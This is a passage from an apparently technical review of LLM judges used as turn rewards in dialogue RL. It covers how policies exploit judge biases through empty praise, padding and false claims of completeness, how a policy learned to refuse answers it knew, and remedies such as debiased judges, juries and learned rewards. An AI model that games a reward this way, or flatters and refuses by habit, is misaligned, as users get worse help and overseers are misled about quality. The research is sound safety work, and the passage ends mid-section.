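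The experiment covers one very small policy, one type of mathematics problem and patterns that the researchers already knew about and had planted. Researchers can't calculate exposure for a habit that nobody has thought of. The replies the judge rejects may also matter. Numerical experiments in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started training with the same acceptance rate and share of hacked replies, but differences among the rejected replies still changed whether and when hacking became established.

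### Exposure of two dialogue habits

Suppose a judge passes or fails each reply from a cooking assistant, and each training step uses 256 replies (all figures here are invented). The assistant sometimes praises the user instead of giving advice, and sometimes claims to have covered everything when it hasn't. People would fail both kinds of reply.

| | Praise instead of advice | False claim of completeness |
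|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's replies | 4% | 0.5% |
| Judge wrongly passes | 30% | 80% |
| Exposure | 256 × 0.04 × 0.3 = 3.1 | 256 × 0.005 × 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Total advantage per step if the average reply passes 20% of the time | +2.6 | +1.9 |
| Total advantage per step if the average reply passes 35% of the time | −1.1 | +1.2 |

A test of the judge alone would flag the false claim, because the judge wrongly rewards it much more often than empty praise. But empty praise is the greater risk once we account for how often each error appears, since the policy writes it eight times as often as the false claim.

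The last two rows use a refinement by Lyu and colleagues, which replaces the false-positive rate with the expected advantage of a reply that shows the pattern. If *q* is the pass rate of the average reply, the total per step is

$$N\,p\,\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

When the average pass rate is 35%, empty praise scores below average and GRPO discourages it, so only the false claim can spread. A similar effect caused the one wrong prediction in four runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary replies 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage. The product *p*(FPR − *q*) also appears in a different form in Shapira and colleagues' formula for the early spread of a habit.

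Real judges usually give turns a graded score, and most replies that open with praise also contain some advice. In such cases, a developer could take the average score of replies with a habit, such as opening with praise, and subtract the average score of all replies to the same message. People would still have to decide whether the habit is bad.

Such a test should use replies from the policy itself. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about moral questions and compared the judge's overall verdicts with its verdicts on three qualities of the arguments. The verdicts on rhetoric matched the overall verdicts most closely when people wrote the arguments, but least closely when the policy did.

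### What spreads to new questions

A habit matters more if it carries over to prompts the policy wasn't trained on. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined which judge errors lead to such habits in 814 training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 750 trivia questions at a time and tested them on other questions. An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always received 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected reward only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time.

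The table compares the effect of each type of error on new questions with its effect on the training questions.

| Error in the grading | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen at random | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects correct answers because a strict judge did | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
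| Rejects correct answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

A judge's errors about single answers hardly spread to other questions. If the judge accepts a wrong answer about one river, the policy memorises it for that question and learns nothing that applies to other rivers. The judge's knowledge hardly transferred either. Policies trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it wrote 32 answers to each question and declined the questions where those answers disagreed most. These graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred.

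A bias toward length did spread to new questions. One grader accepted all correct answers but also 80% of wrong answers with at least five words, and policies trained with it gave longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs. Yue and Vance's explanation is that the form of an answer doesn't depend on the question, so the policy can use it anywhere. This result probably applies most directly to dialogue, since headings, affirmations and self-praise are also matters of form. A bias toward headings could affect every turn, while a factual error about yeast might affect only a few.

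A preference that spreads isn't always harmful. Training with one judge, OLMo-2-13B, led Llama to answer one set of questions in full sentences, which made its answers about twice as long. It also correctly answered roughly a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Another language model checked these answers, and Yue and Vance note that it graded a few generously.

Answers can grow longer during training even when the reward does not favour length. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, answers still grew after a penalty had removed the judge's preference for long ones. The study suggests that phrases the judge rewarded tended to occur in longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues describe this kind of side effect.

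### Twelve verdicts

In the most striking case, the effect of the judge's errors spread to a whole category of questions. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, that did not appear in its training questions. Yue and Vance then trained it with a judge that accepted only the 35% of answers it was most confident about. The training questions included 12 about former-state capitals that Llama could already name, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 states. When the researchers blocked that phrase, Llama named the correct capital in 94% of those cases.

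A strict judge differs from a lenient one in many ways, so the experiment isolated the cause by copying a more lenient judge's rejections and changing only the verdicts on the 12 capitals by hand. The lenient judge accepted as many answers as the answer key would.

| Verdicts on the 12 training answers | Known former-state capitals refused | Known present-day capitals refused | "I don't know" on all new questions |
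|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 5% | 0% | 8% |
| All rejected | 90% | 2% | 6% |

Each row averages three runs, and every run in the second row lost far more capitals than any run in the first. Twelve verdicts out of 750 caused the loss. The loss does not show in the last column, because the policy declined slightly fewer questions overall.

The policies also treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. At the strict level, the OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama policies trained with this judge refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% of the time on present-day ones.

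In dialogue, the equivalent of a category might be a type of turn. If a judge marks down clarifying questions whenever the user sounds upset, a dozen such verdicts might be enough to make the policy stop asking upset users any questions, while hardly changing how often it asks questions overall. This is speculation. Yue and Vance looked for a similar effect with open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers weren't concentrated in any category, so there was nothing to train on. Their set-up also makes it easy for a policy to give up on a category, because "I don't know" always earns half a point. They also used a strong KL penalty, and the policies' answers changed much more without it.

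### A jury and the policy's own vote

Yue and Vance also trained policies on the majority verdict of five judges from different developers. The jury was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But at the same strict level it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state capitals, and the policies trained on its verdicts refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the ones they had known. Voting didn't help because the judges made the same mistakes. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases. A looser jury rejected only two to four of the 12, fewer than comparable single judges, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

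The reward that did keep the category used no judge. Before training, the model answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers matched, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the real answer key, averaged over two models and three sets of questions. They refused about 10% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method did worse in one of the six combinations of model and question set, where Qwen often repeated the same wrong answer. That combination needed a stricter threshold, and choosing one requires some questions with known answers.

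*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports that rewarding a model with its own opinion can also fail badly when the model judges an answer it is shown, because its verdict then doesn't track whether the answer is correct. Yue and Vance's vote avoids this because the model never assesses a finished answer and the key is fixed before training starts, so the policy can't increase its reward by becoming more persuasive.

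The vote would be difficult to apply to dialogue. It works for trivia because two answers either name the same city or they don't. Thirty-two replies to the message about the bread dough would all be worded differently, and deciding which of them agree would probably require another judge.

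## Attempts to correct the judge

Most dialogue training still depends on a judge, so researchers have tried to correct its biases. Changing the judge's prompt has had mixed results. In Soumik's tests, the prompt that raised some judges' agreement with people also strengthened their preference for filler. Other remedies change the judge itself, the way it produces a reward, or the criteria it applies. In most trials of these remedies, researchers measured whether the judge improved but did not train a policy with it.

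| Remedy | Tested on | Policy trained with the corrected judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the judge on biased examples | Isolated answers | No |
| Add a second model that checks verdicts for bias | Isolated answers | No |
| Have the judge reason before its verdict | Isolated answers | No |
| Remove a feature from a reward model's internal state | Isolated answers | No, but the model picked the best of 64 replies |
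| Give one judge several prompts in turn | Last reply of a long conversation | No |
| Distil five judges into one | Mostly whole dialogues | No |
| Write new criteria for each turn | Single turns and simulated conversations | Yes |
| Match the judge to human annotators | Single turns and live conversations | No, its verdicts changed written instructions |

### Training a judge to resist bias

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of twelve biases, and trained judges to resist them. The benchmark starts from pairs of answers that people have compared. For seven of the biases, including those towards length, flattery and attractive formatting, a language model rewrites both answers so that the worse one has the feature and the better one lacks it. In one example, the better answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while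 the worse one cites an invented reference work to support the opposite. Other tests swap the order of the answers, claim that 90% of people prefer the worse one, or open the better one by stating the writer's gender or race. A stronger model discards rewritten pairs if the worse answer has become the better one.

The main measure, the *bias sensitivity rate*, is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

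$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts correct before}}$$

A judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of the share of correct verdicts it loses. Two scalar reward models built on Llama both judged 83% of the original pairs correctly, but one lost 23% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 11%.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write additional wrong answers for the training data, each with a subtle error and one of the features. They first trained the generative judge to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on a small set of examples. They then trained it with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer and a penalty for output in the wrong format.

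For scalar judges they used *contrastive learning*, which compares the score of the better answer, *s*<sup>+</sup>, with the scores of several worse ones at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde s_i/\tau}}$$

Here *s*<sup>−</sup> is the score of the ordinary worse answer, the *s̃* terms are the scores of the worse answers with added features, and τ is 0.5. If the better answer scores 2, the ordinary worse one 1 and a flattering worse one 2.5, the loss is 1.35. Lowering the flattering answer's score to 1 reduces the loss to 0.24, so training pushes that score down.

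The table shows the effect of adding the biased examples.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on biased pairs | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| | Without biased examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| | With biased examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | Without biased examples | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
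| | With biased examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | Without biased examples | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| | With biased examples | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

The biased examples account for most of the improvement. For the scalar Qwen judge, adding them to an ordinary pairwise loss already lowered the rate to 14.4%, while contrastive learning without them lowered it only to 30.4%.

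However, the training seems to have overcorrected. A judge that ignored the added features should be about equally accurate on the original and the biased pairs. The judges trained with biased examples were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate on the biased pairs, so they may have learned to penalize the features. The extra answers with a feature were always wrong, so marking down every flattering or heavily formatted answer would have worked well in training. It would also work in most of the tests, where the worse answer again has the feature. The bias sensitivity rate can't detect this, because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong.

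The filter may explain part of the difference, since it could have left pairs that are easier to judge. Adding the features to the better answers as well would show how much of the difference is due to overcorrection. In dialogue, training with a judge that overcorrects might make a policy avoid reassurance even when a user needs it.

The generative judge lost little general ability, scoring 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on four other benchmarks than the one trained without biased examples. Using four times as many of these examples did not reduce bias further, and accuracy on one of the benchmarks fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

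### A second model that questions the verdict

Developers can't retrain a commercial judge without access to its weights. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and add a second model, a *reasoning-based bias detector*. The detector takes the question, the answers and the verdict, and generates an analysis of whether bias affected the verdict. If it reports bias, the judge receives the analysis and evaluates the answers again. This repeats until the detector reports no bias or the exchange reaches a set limit.

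Yang and colleagues trained the bias detector on 1,670 analyses by a larger model. They kept only analyses that correctly identified whether a verdict was biased, counting it as biased if an edit had changed it from correct to wrong. An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges on four kinds of bias by an average of 18.5 points.

The largest gains were on a rather artificial test of length bias, in which the correct answer to a mathematics problem was just the final number and the wrong answer was a full worked solution. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2%, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 20.2% to 92.0%. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 51.8% to 58.8%.

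Some of the gain probably did not come from removing bias. With the detector, Llama judged 92.0% of the pairs correctly when the correct answer was very short, but only 44.0% correctly in both that version and the original. So for 48% of the problems, it was right only when the correct answer was very short. The detector may have solved the problem for the judge or taught it to favour short answers.

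Yang and colleagues tested for a learned preference of this kind with problems in which the longer answer was always correct. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels had done well on the ordinary test but got every one of these wrong, apparently because it had learned to prefer short answers. The detector trained on written analyses still did well. Zhou and colleagues' judges would need a similar test before anyone could rule out overcorrection.

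### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge can also do its own reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. They tested only the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, for bias. The table shows how often that model's verdict stayed the same after each change.

| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
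|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Answer attributed to a named model or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Answer attributed to a member of a social group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant story about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Average | 85.3% | 91.1% |

Reasoning reduced length and order bias the most, but length bias was still the largest. Even with reasoning, padding the worse answer changed about one verdict in six, and a policy can easily learn to pad its replies.

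The judge's consistency was about 91% with reasoning and 85% without it. We can't tell how much of this gain is lower noise rather than less bias, because both modes sampled their output at random and the unedited prompt wasn't repeated. Consistent judgments can also be wrong, but reasoning did improve accuracy from 60% to 79% on a set of difficult chat comparisons, and it used only 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation.

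On questions about safety, a detailed rubric worked better than reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter judge was right 95.3% of the time with the rubric, compared with 87.7% when it reasoned instead. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety decisions depend on specific policies that a judge can't work out by reasoning. The same may be true of decisions about tone or length if they depend on what a developer wants.

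### Removing a feature from the reward

In *mechanistic reward shaping*, researchers change the calculation inside a scalar reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied it to five reward models. A reward model turns a conversation and reply into a long list of numbers, *h*, and calculates the reward from that list. To find the part of *h* that represents length, they averaged it over long correct answers and over short correct answers to the same questions, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction *p*, which they subtract from *h*:

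$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

At α = 1, nothing of *h* remains along *p*. In the common design where the reward is a weighted sum, *r* = *w* · *h*, the new reward is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The factor *p* · *h* measures how strongly the reply shows the feature, and *w* · *p* measures how much the model rewards it. If the model penalises the feature, *w* · *p* is negative and the correction raises the reward instead of lowering it, so the same procedure can correct a bias in either direction.

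The oldest of the five models favoured long answers, while several newer ones, which developers had trained to resist length bias, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

| Bias | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Present in all five models, in different directions | Much smaller |
| Dislike of uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Smaller in all five |
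| Position in a list of options | Choices varied by 2 to 28% with position | Smaller in three of the five |
| Agreement with the user | Models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24 to 63% of cases | Persisted |
| Style of particular language models | Correlations with the reward of about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | Persisted |

The agreement figures cover only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain them. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward agreement with the method they used for length, but the correction also reduced agreement with users who were right, or did other damage. They conclude that agreement overlaps too much with useful information for a single direction to separate the two. This is a problem for dialogue training, where flattery is one of the main concerns.

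Even for simpler biases, the correction needs tuning. In one test, Fein and colleagues had the reward models choose between low, medium and high statements of confidence, and measured how well these choices correlated with whether the answer was correct. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For another model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1.

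The experiment closest to training used *best-of-N* selection, in which a policy writes several replies and the reward model picks one. With 64 replies to each of 512 standalone prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. This within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for GRPO. The correction did not visibly harm the accuracy of the selected answers on mathematics problems, which rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

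Selection only chooses among replies the policy already produces, whereas training changes what it produces. Removing the reward for one feature can also change others, as in Fein and Lamparth's own work on reward bias substitution, which is a reason to test the correction in training.

### What a vote removes

Using several judges is an obvious remedy for the biases of one. If five judges each choose the reply that people prefer in 80% of pairs, and their errors are independent, the majority chooses it in 94% of pairs.

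Now suppose that in 15% of pairs the worse reply opens with an affirmation and all five judges choose it. Their other errors are independent, and each judge is still right 80% of the time. The majority is right in only 85% of pairs, and 99% of its errors favour affirmation, compared with three quarters of a single judge's errors.

Voting has removed independent errors but not shared ones. Yue and Vance's jury of five kept its blind spot for the capitals of former states because its members shared it. In GRPO, voting could even help the habit of affirmation spread, because noise in the scores had been weakening the bonus for it.

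Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, avoid the expense of running a jury by distilling one into a single model, MTDEval. Five leading models compared about 11,000 pairs of dialogues, both overall and on ten qualities such as relevance and emotional tone. Tang and colleagues then trained a small network, attached to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the better dialogue. Training also estimates how reliable each judge is. If dialogue B is better, the probability of a set of verdicts is

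$$\Pr(r^1,\dots,r^5 \mid \text{B is better}) = \prod_{j=1}^{5} \alpha_j^{\,r^j}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-r^j}$$

Here *r<sup>j</sup>* is 1 if judge *j* picks B and 0 if it picks A, and α<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability that judge *j* picks B when B is better. A similar formula covers the case where A is better.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the judges err independently. If all five are right 80% of the time, five votes for B count as odds of 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024 to 1, that B is better. In the example with affirmations, the odds that a unanimous verdict is right are only about 4 to 1. The formula therefore treats a shared preference as near-certain proof of quality. The reliability estimates can't correct this error because they come from the same verdicts.

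MTDEval still predicts human preferences well. On pairs of everyday conversations, excluding ties, it chose the dialogue that people preferred in 81.9% of cases, compared with 78.2 to 80.7% for four of the large models that supplied its training labels. It scores a dialogue in about a tenth of a second. Training on all five judges worked better than training on any one. But leaving out the most reliable judge cut accuracy by at most 1.6 points on any pairwise test, as we would expect if the judges mostly share the same information. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that MTDEval may inherit the judges' biases.

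### Three prompts and the ties between them

In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that come from misunderstanding a conversation. They used conversations with at least four user messages and asked GPT-4o which of two final replies was better. One prompt has the judge label the *dialogue acts* in each turn, such as asking a question, thanking someone or giving feedback. Users changed their dialogue acts from one message to the next about 73% of the time, so a reply that suits the opening request may not suit the latest message.

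The other prompt asks the judge which reply better satisfies each of twelve conversational *maxims*. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Ramnath and colleagues use an extended version of his list, in which some maxims concern AI assistants in particular.

The combination they call a jury uses three prompts in sequence, without a vote. GPT-4o first compares the replies in both orders using dialogue acts. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie and the maxims prompt decides. If that also produces a tie, a plain prompt that asks for an explanation decides. The table compares this sequence with the plain prompt alone and shows what happened to the ties left by the first prompt.

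| Data set | Plain prompt: correct | Full sequence: correct | Ties resolved correctly (share of all pairs) | Ties resolved wrongly (share of all pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, test set | 55.9% | 64.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| Anthropic, training set | 57.8% | 66.2% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| WildFeedback | 75.0% | 80.2% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| Nectar | 75.9% | 80.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

The full sequence was more accurate everywhere, but Ramnath and colleagues count a tie as a failure, so even breaking ties at random would improve accuracy. On the Anthropic test set, the later prompts resolved ties wrongly more often than correctly. Breaking these ties could do more harm than good in training, because a tie can give both replies the same reward, while a wrong verdict reinforces the worse one. Ramnath and colleagues also found that many tied replies were equivalent or equally plausible.

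All three prompts go to the same model, so its own preferences can persist through every stage. The researchers also tried ending the sequence with a separate reward model. The best version reached 83.1% on Nectar but 67.0% on the Anthropic test set, where the best reward model alone reached 68.7%.

### New criteria for each turn

A judge may also apply the wrong criteria. Someone in distress might first need comfort and later want advice, but a fixed rubric rewards the same mix of the two throughout. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, a method that writes a new rubric for each turn. It is the only remedy in the opening table that was tested by training a policy with it.

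A model with 8 billion parameters reads the conversation so far and assigns weights to understanding the user's situation, acknowledging the user's feelings and helping the user move forward. It also writes specific criteria for each of these three dimensions. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores candidate replies on the criteria, and the reward is

$$r = \sum_{d} w_d \cdot \text{mean}(s_{d,1}, s_{d,2}, \dots)$$

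where *w<sub>d</sub>* is the weight of dimension *d* and the *s* terms are the scores on its criteria.

Suppose a comforting reply scores 0.5 for understanding, 0.9 for feelings and 0.2 for moving forward, and a practical one scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the comforting reply gets a total of 0.71 and the practical one 0.51. Later in the conversation, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the comforting reply gets 0.43 and the practical one 0.71. GRPO compares all candidates for a turn using the same rubric.

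Huang and colleagues first trained the rubric writer on about 1,500 example rubrics. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared, rewarding rubrics that scored the preferred reply higher. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics favoured the reply that people preferred in 59.4% of cases and the other reply in 29.1%, with ties in the rest. Before the training on human preferences, the figures were 47.6% and 28.3%. Most of the improvement came from fewer ties, and the rubrics still favoured the less popular reply nearly a third of the time.

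Huang and colleagues tested the rubrics in training by replacing the reward in two existing methods with them. One method was RLVER, which trains a model on the emotional reactions of a simulated user. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, and three LLM judges evaluated the trained models on SentientBench and EMPA, two benchmarks of emotional support that use whole conversations.

| Evaluating judge | SentientBench: RLVER | SentientBench: with CARE | EMPA: RLVER | EMPA: with CARE |
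|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.5 | 91.4 | 26.1 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.1 | 98.9 | 14.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0 | 96.5 | 19.2 | 38.4 |

The gains were large under all three judges, but on EMPA they ranged from 19 points with GPT-5.5 to about 69 with each of the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from the same family as the training judge, which could inflate its scores. The gain was just as large with Gemini, though all three judges could still share a preference.

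Human evidence therefore matters here. Fifteen annotators with a background in psychology read sampled conversations and chose the best of three replies without knowing which model wrote them. They chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for RLVER and 23.9% for MICA, the other existing method. The CARE and RLVER policies used the same training method with different rewards, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward better than the human evaluations of PEER and Kardia-R1 did. But the annotators chose single replies in conversations they hadn't taken part in, so their choices can't confirm the gains over whole conversations.

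Huang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the evaluator. The SentientBench score fell from 91.4 to 64.2 with equal weights, to 41.6 with fixed criteria, and to 28.2 with the rubric writer from before the training on human preferences. The last drop is surprisingly large, since that training had only modestly improved the rubrics' agreement with people. Small improvements in a reward may add up over many updates, or the judges' preferences may have magnified the difference.

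CARE mainly addresses rubric error. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores a long or florid reply too high on acknowledging feelings, better weights can limit the effect, but the scores remain biased.

### Matching a judge to people

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) adjusted a judge's rubric using human annotations before using the judge. Their system, GUIDE, improves an AI facilitator for text conversations among three people. The judge compares two possible actions at the same point in a conversation, either of which can be staying silent. Its verdicts agreed with those of the human annotators at a kappa of 0.70.

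The facilitator has fixed weights and follows a *playbook*, a list of written rules that starts out empty. One language model draws lessons from past conversations, participants' survey answers and the results of their tasks. Another turns the lessons into changes to the playbook. The judge then compares the facilitator's actions under the new and old playbooks without seeing which playbook produced which. The facilitator lists the rules behind each action, so the system can trace results to individual rules and remove those that repeatedly do harm.

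Many of the final playbook's 53 rules specify when the facilitator should keep quiet, such as during a rapid exchange or after one participant has asked another a question. On 736 decisions from new conversations, the judge preferred the learned facilitator to one that followed expert-written instructions, with a win rate of 61.4% when ties count as half. Because the same judge had guided the learning, this result could reflect the judge's own preferences.

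Liu and colleagues therefore tested the playbook in 462 live conversations within 154 groups. They compared these with 432 earlier conversations in which the facilitator had followed the expert instructions. Each group discussed a policy question, negotiated over money and chose a charity. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| Outcome | Expert instructions | Learned playbook | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
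| Friction and anger (lower is better) | 1.60 | 1.42 | < 0.001 |
| Comfort speaking | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
| Psychological safety | 4.62 | 4.67 | 0.057 |
| Felt heard | 4.35 | 4.40 | 0.20 |
| Group was productive | 4.09 | 4.07 | 0.75 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% | 0.27 |
| Groups that reached a valid division of the money | 84.6% | 76.8% | 0.11 |

The reduction in friction is the clearest improvement. The gain in comfort is tiny and barely statistically significant, which is weak evidence when a study tests so many outcomes. Fewer groups completed the two tasks with the learned playbook, which could be chance or a real loss. The facilitator wrote 29% fewer words.

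Liu and colleagues tested the two facilitators in consecutive studies with different people, rather than assigning groups at random. Participants in the second study began with lower expectations of AI facilitation (3.93 compared with 4.10), and other differences between the participants might explain part of the change in friction. The comparison also can't isolate the judge's contribution, because the playbook drew on participants' feedback as well as the judge's verdicts.

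Participants' satisfaction also did not match the judge's preference for the learned facilitator. Satisfaction exceeded participants' initial willingness to have an AI facilitator by 0.08 points with the learned playbook and 0.09 with the expert instructions. Liu and colleagues point to a limitation of judging decisions one at a time. Silence may be the better choice at each of ten turns, but participants may find a facilitator unhelpful if it stays silent for all ten.

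## Turn rewards that rely less on a judge's opinion

Even after a judge is corrected for bias, the reward for each turn still depends on the judge's opinion. Some researchers instead base turn rewards on the result of the whole conversation, changes in the user's state, or facts that a program can check. These sources can limit a judge's influence, but a language model often still scores the result, simulates the user, or supplies the reward where no check exists.

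### Learning turn rewards from outcomes

Hindsight labels start from a final score, but a judge decides how much credit each turn gets. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ITPO, a method that replaces that judge with a model that learns which replies tend to go with good results.

The learning model starts as a copy of the policy. It and a fixed reference model each assign a probability to every token the policy wrote, and the reward for a token *y* is

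$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{learn}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where β is a scaling factor. If the learning model gives a token a probability of 20% and the reference model gives it 10%, the logarithm is 0.69. Adding up the rewards for all the policy's tokens gives a total *S* for the conversation. Training brings σ(*S*), a prediction between 0 and 1, closer to the actual outcome *R* by minimising

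$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log \sigma(S) - (1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(S)\big)$$

Training sets a target only for the total reward, so nobody has to label individual turns. The model can still learn rewards for individual turns because similar replies occur in many conversations. For example, if tutors who ask for the missing part of a problem usually reach the right answer, the learning model predicts outcomes better when it gives such questions a higher probability, and their tokens then earn positive rewards.

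The reward for a turn, *S<sub>k</sub>*, is the sum of its token rewards. Wang and colleagues prefer turn rewards to token rewards because token rewards are unstable. In one tutoring conversation, the reward for the same word kept changing during training, and words such as "with" and "please" received high rewards. The ranking of whole turns settled quickly. From step 20 onward, the first reply, which cleared up an ambiguity, ranked highest.

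A second version, Norm-ITPO, uses these sums to divide the outcome:

$$\text{reward}_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{S_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\eta}}$$

With an outcome of 0.8 and η set to 1, three replies with sums of 1, 0 and −1 get rewards of 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. The smaller η is, the more of the reward goes to the reply with the highest sum. Because the rewards always add up to the outcome, a good reply gets a smaller reward under Norm-ITPO when the other replies are also good, as it did under Sotopia-RL's scaled rule.

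### Learned credit against a judge's credit

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on three tasks with a simulated user. In tutoring, the user reveals a mathematics problem bit by bit. In writing, a program measures how much the draft overlaps with a target document. In medical consultations, an LLM judge scores the diagnosis and advice. In one baseline, Qwen2.5-14B, which also played the user, decided each turn's share of the outcome. The comparison therefore changes how credit is divided among turns but uses the same outcome measure.

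In each cell, the first figure is for GRPO and the second for RLOO, a similar method that subtracts the average reward of the other conversations in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Turn rewards | Tutoring: correct answers (%) | Writing: overlap score | Medical: judge's score | Tutoring: thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every turn | 26.4 / 29.1 | 39.3 / 37.4 | 66.4 / 65.1 | 0.98 / 1.44 |
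| Divided by a judge | 30.6 / 28.9 | 42.5 / 42.3 | 63.1 / 66.8 | 1.60 / 1.24 |
| ITPO | 26.4 / 29.1 | 44.6 / 44.6 | 67.6 / 68.4 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Norm-ITPO | 31.1 / 32.5 | 42.8 / 44.8 | 71.7 / 69.2 | 0.84 / 0.62 |

Policies trained with Norm-ITPO did better than judge-trained policies in all six comparisons, but two of the leads under GRPO were half a point or less, and the results table gives no margins of error. Under GRPO, the policy trained with ITPO without normalisation got fewer tutoring answers right than the judge-trained policy.

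The last column is the only evidence here about style. In tutoring, the judge-trained policies wrote about twice as much as the Norm-ITPO policies, even though every run had the same length penalty. That could reflect a length bias in the judge, but under RLOO the policy wrote even more when every turn got the same reward and no judge divided the credit.

Wang and colleagues also asked three experts to agree on the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO matched 48 of the 64 choices and Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, compared with 16 expected by chance. A strong judge was thus better than the learned rewards at finding the turns the experts considered best or worst. The experiment doesn't show how a policy trained with such a judge would compare with one trained on the learned rewards, because the judge used in training was a much smaller model.

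ITPO can't correct a biased outcome score. If the medical judge gives higher scores to conversations with a lot of reassurance, the learning model will learn to predict success from reassurance and reward the turns that contain it. The judge's taste has less influence in tutoring, where it only checks the final answer. Even with a perfect outcome measure, a harmless habit could earn credit because it happens to be common in successful conversations. Zhang's survey therefore classes unchecked rewards based on such probability ratios as proxies for credit, like a judge's scores.

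### A reward for changing the user's mood

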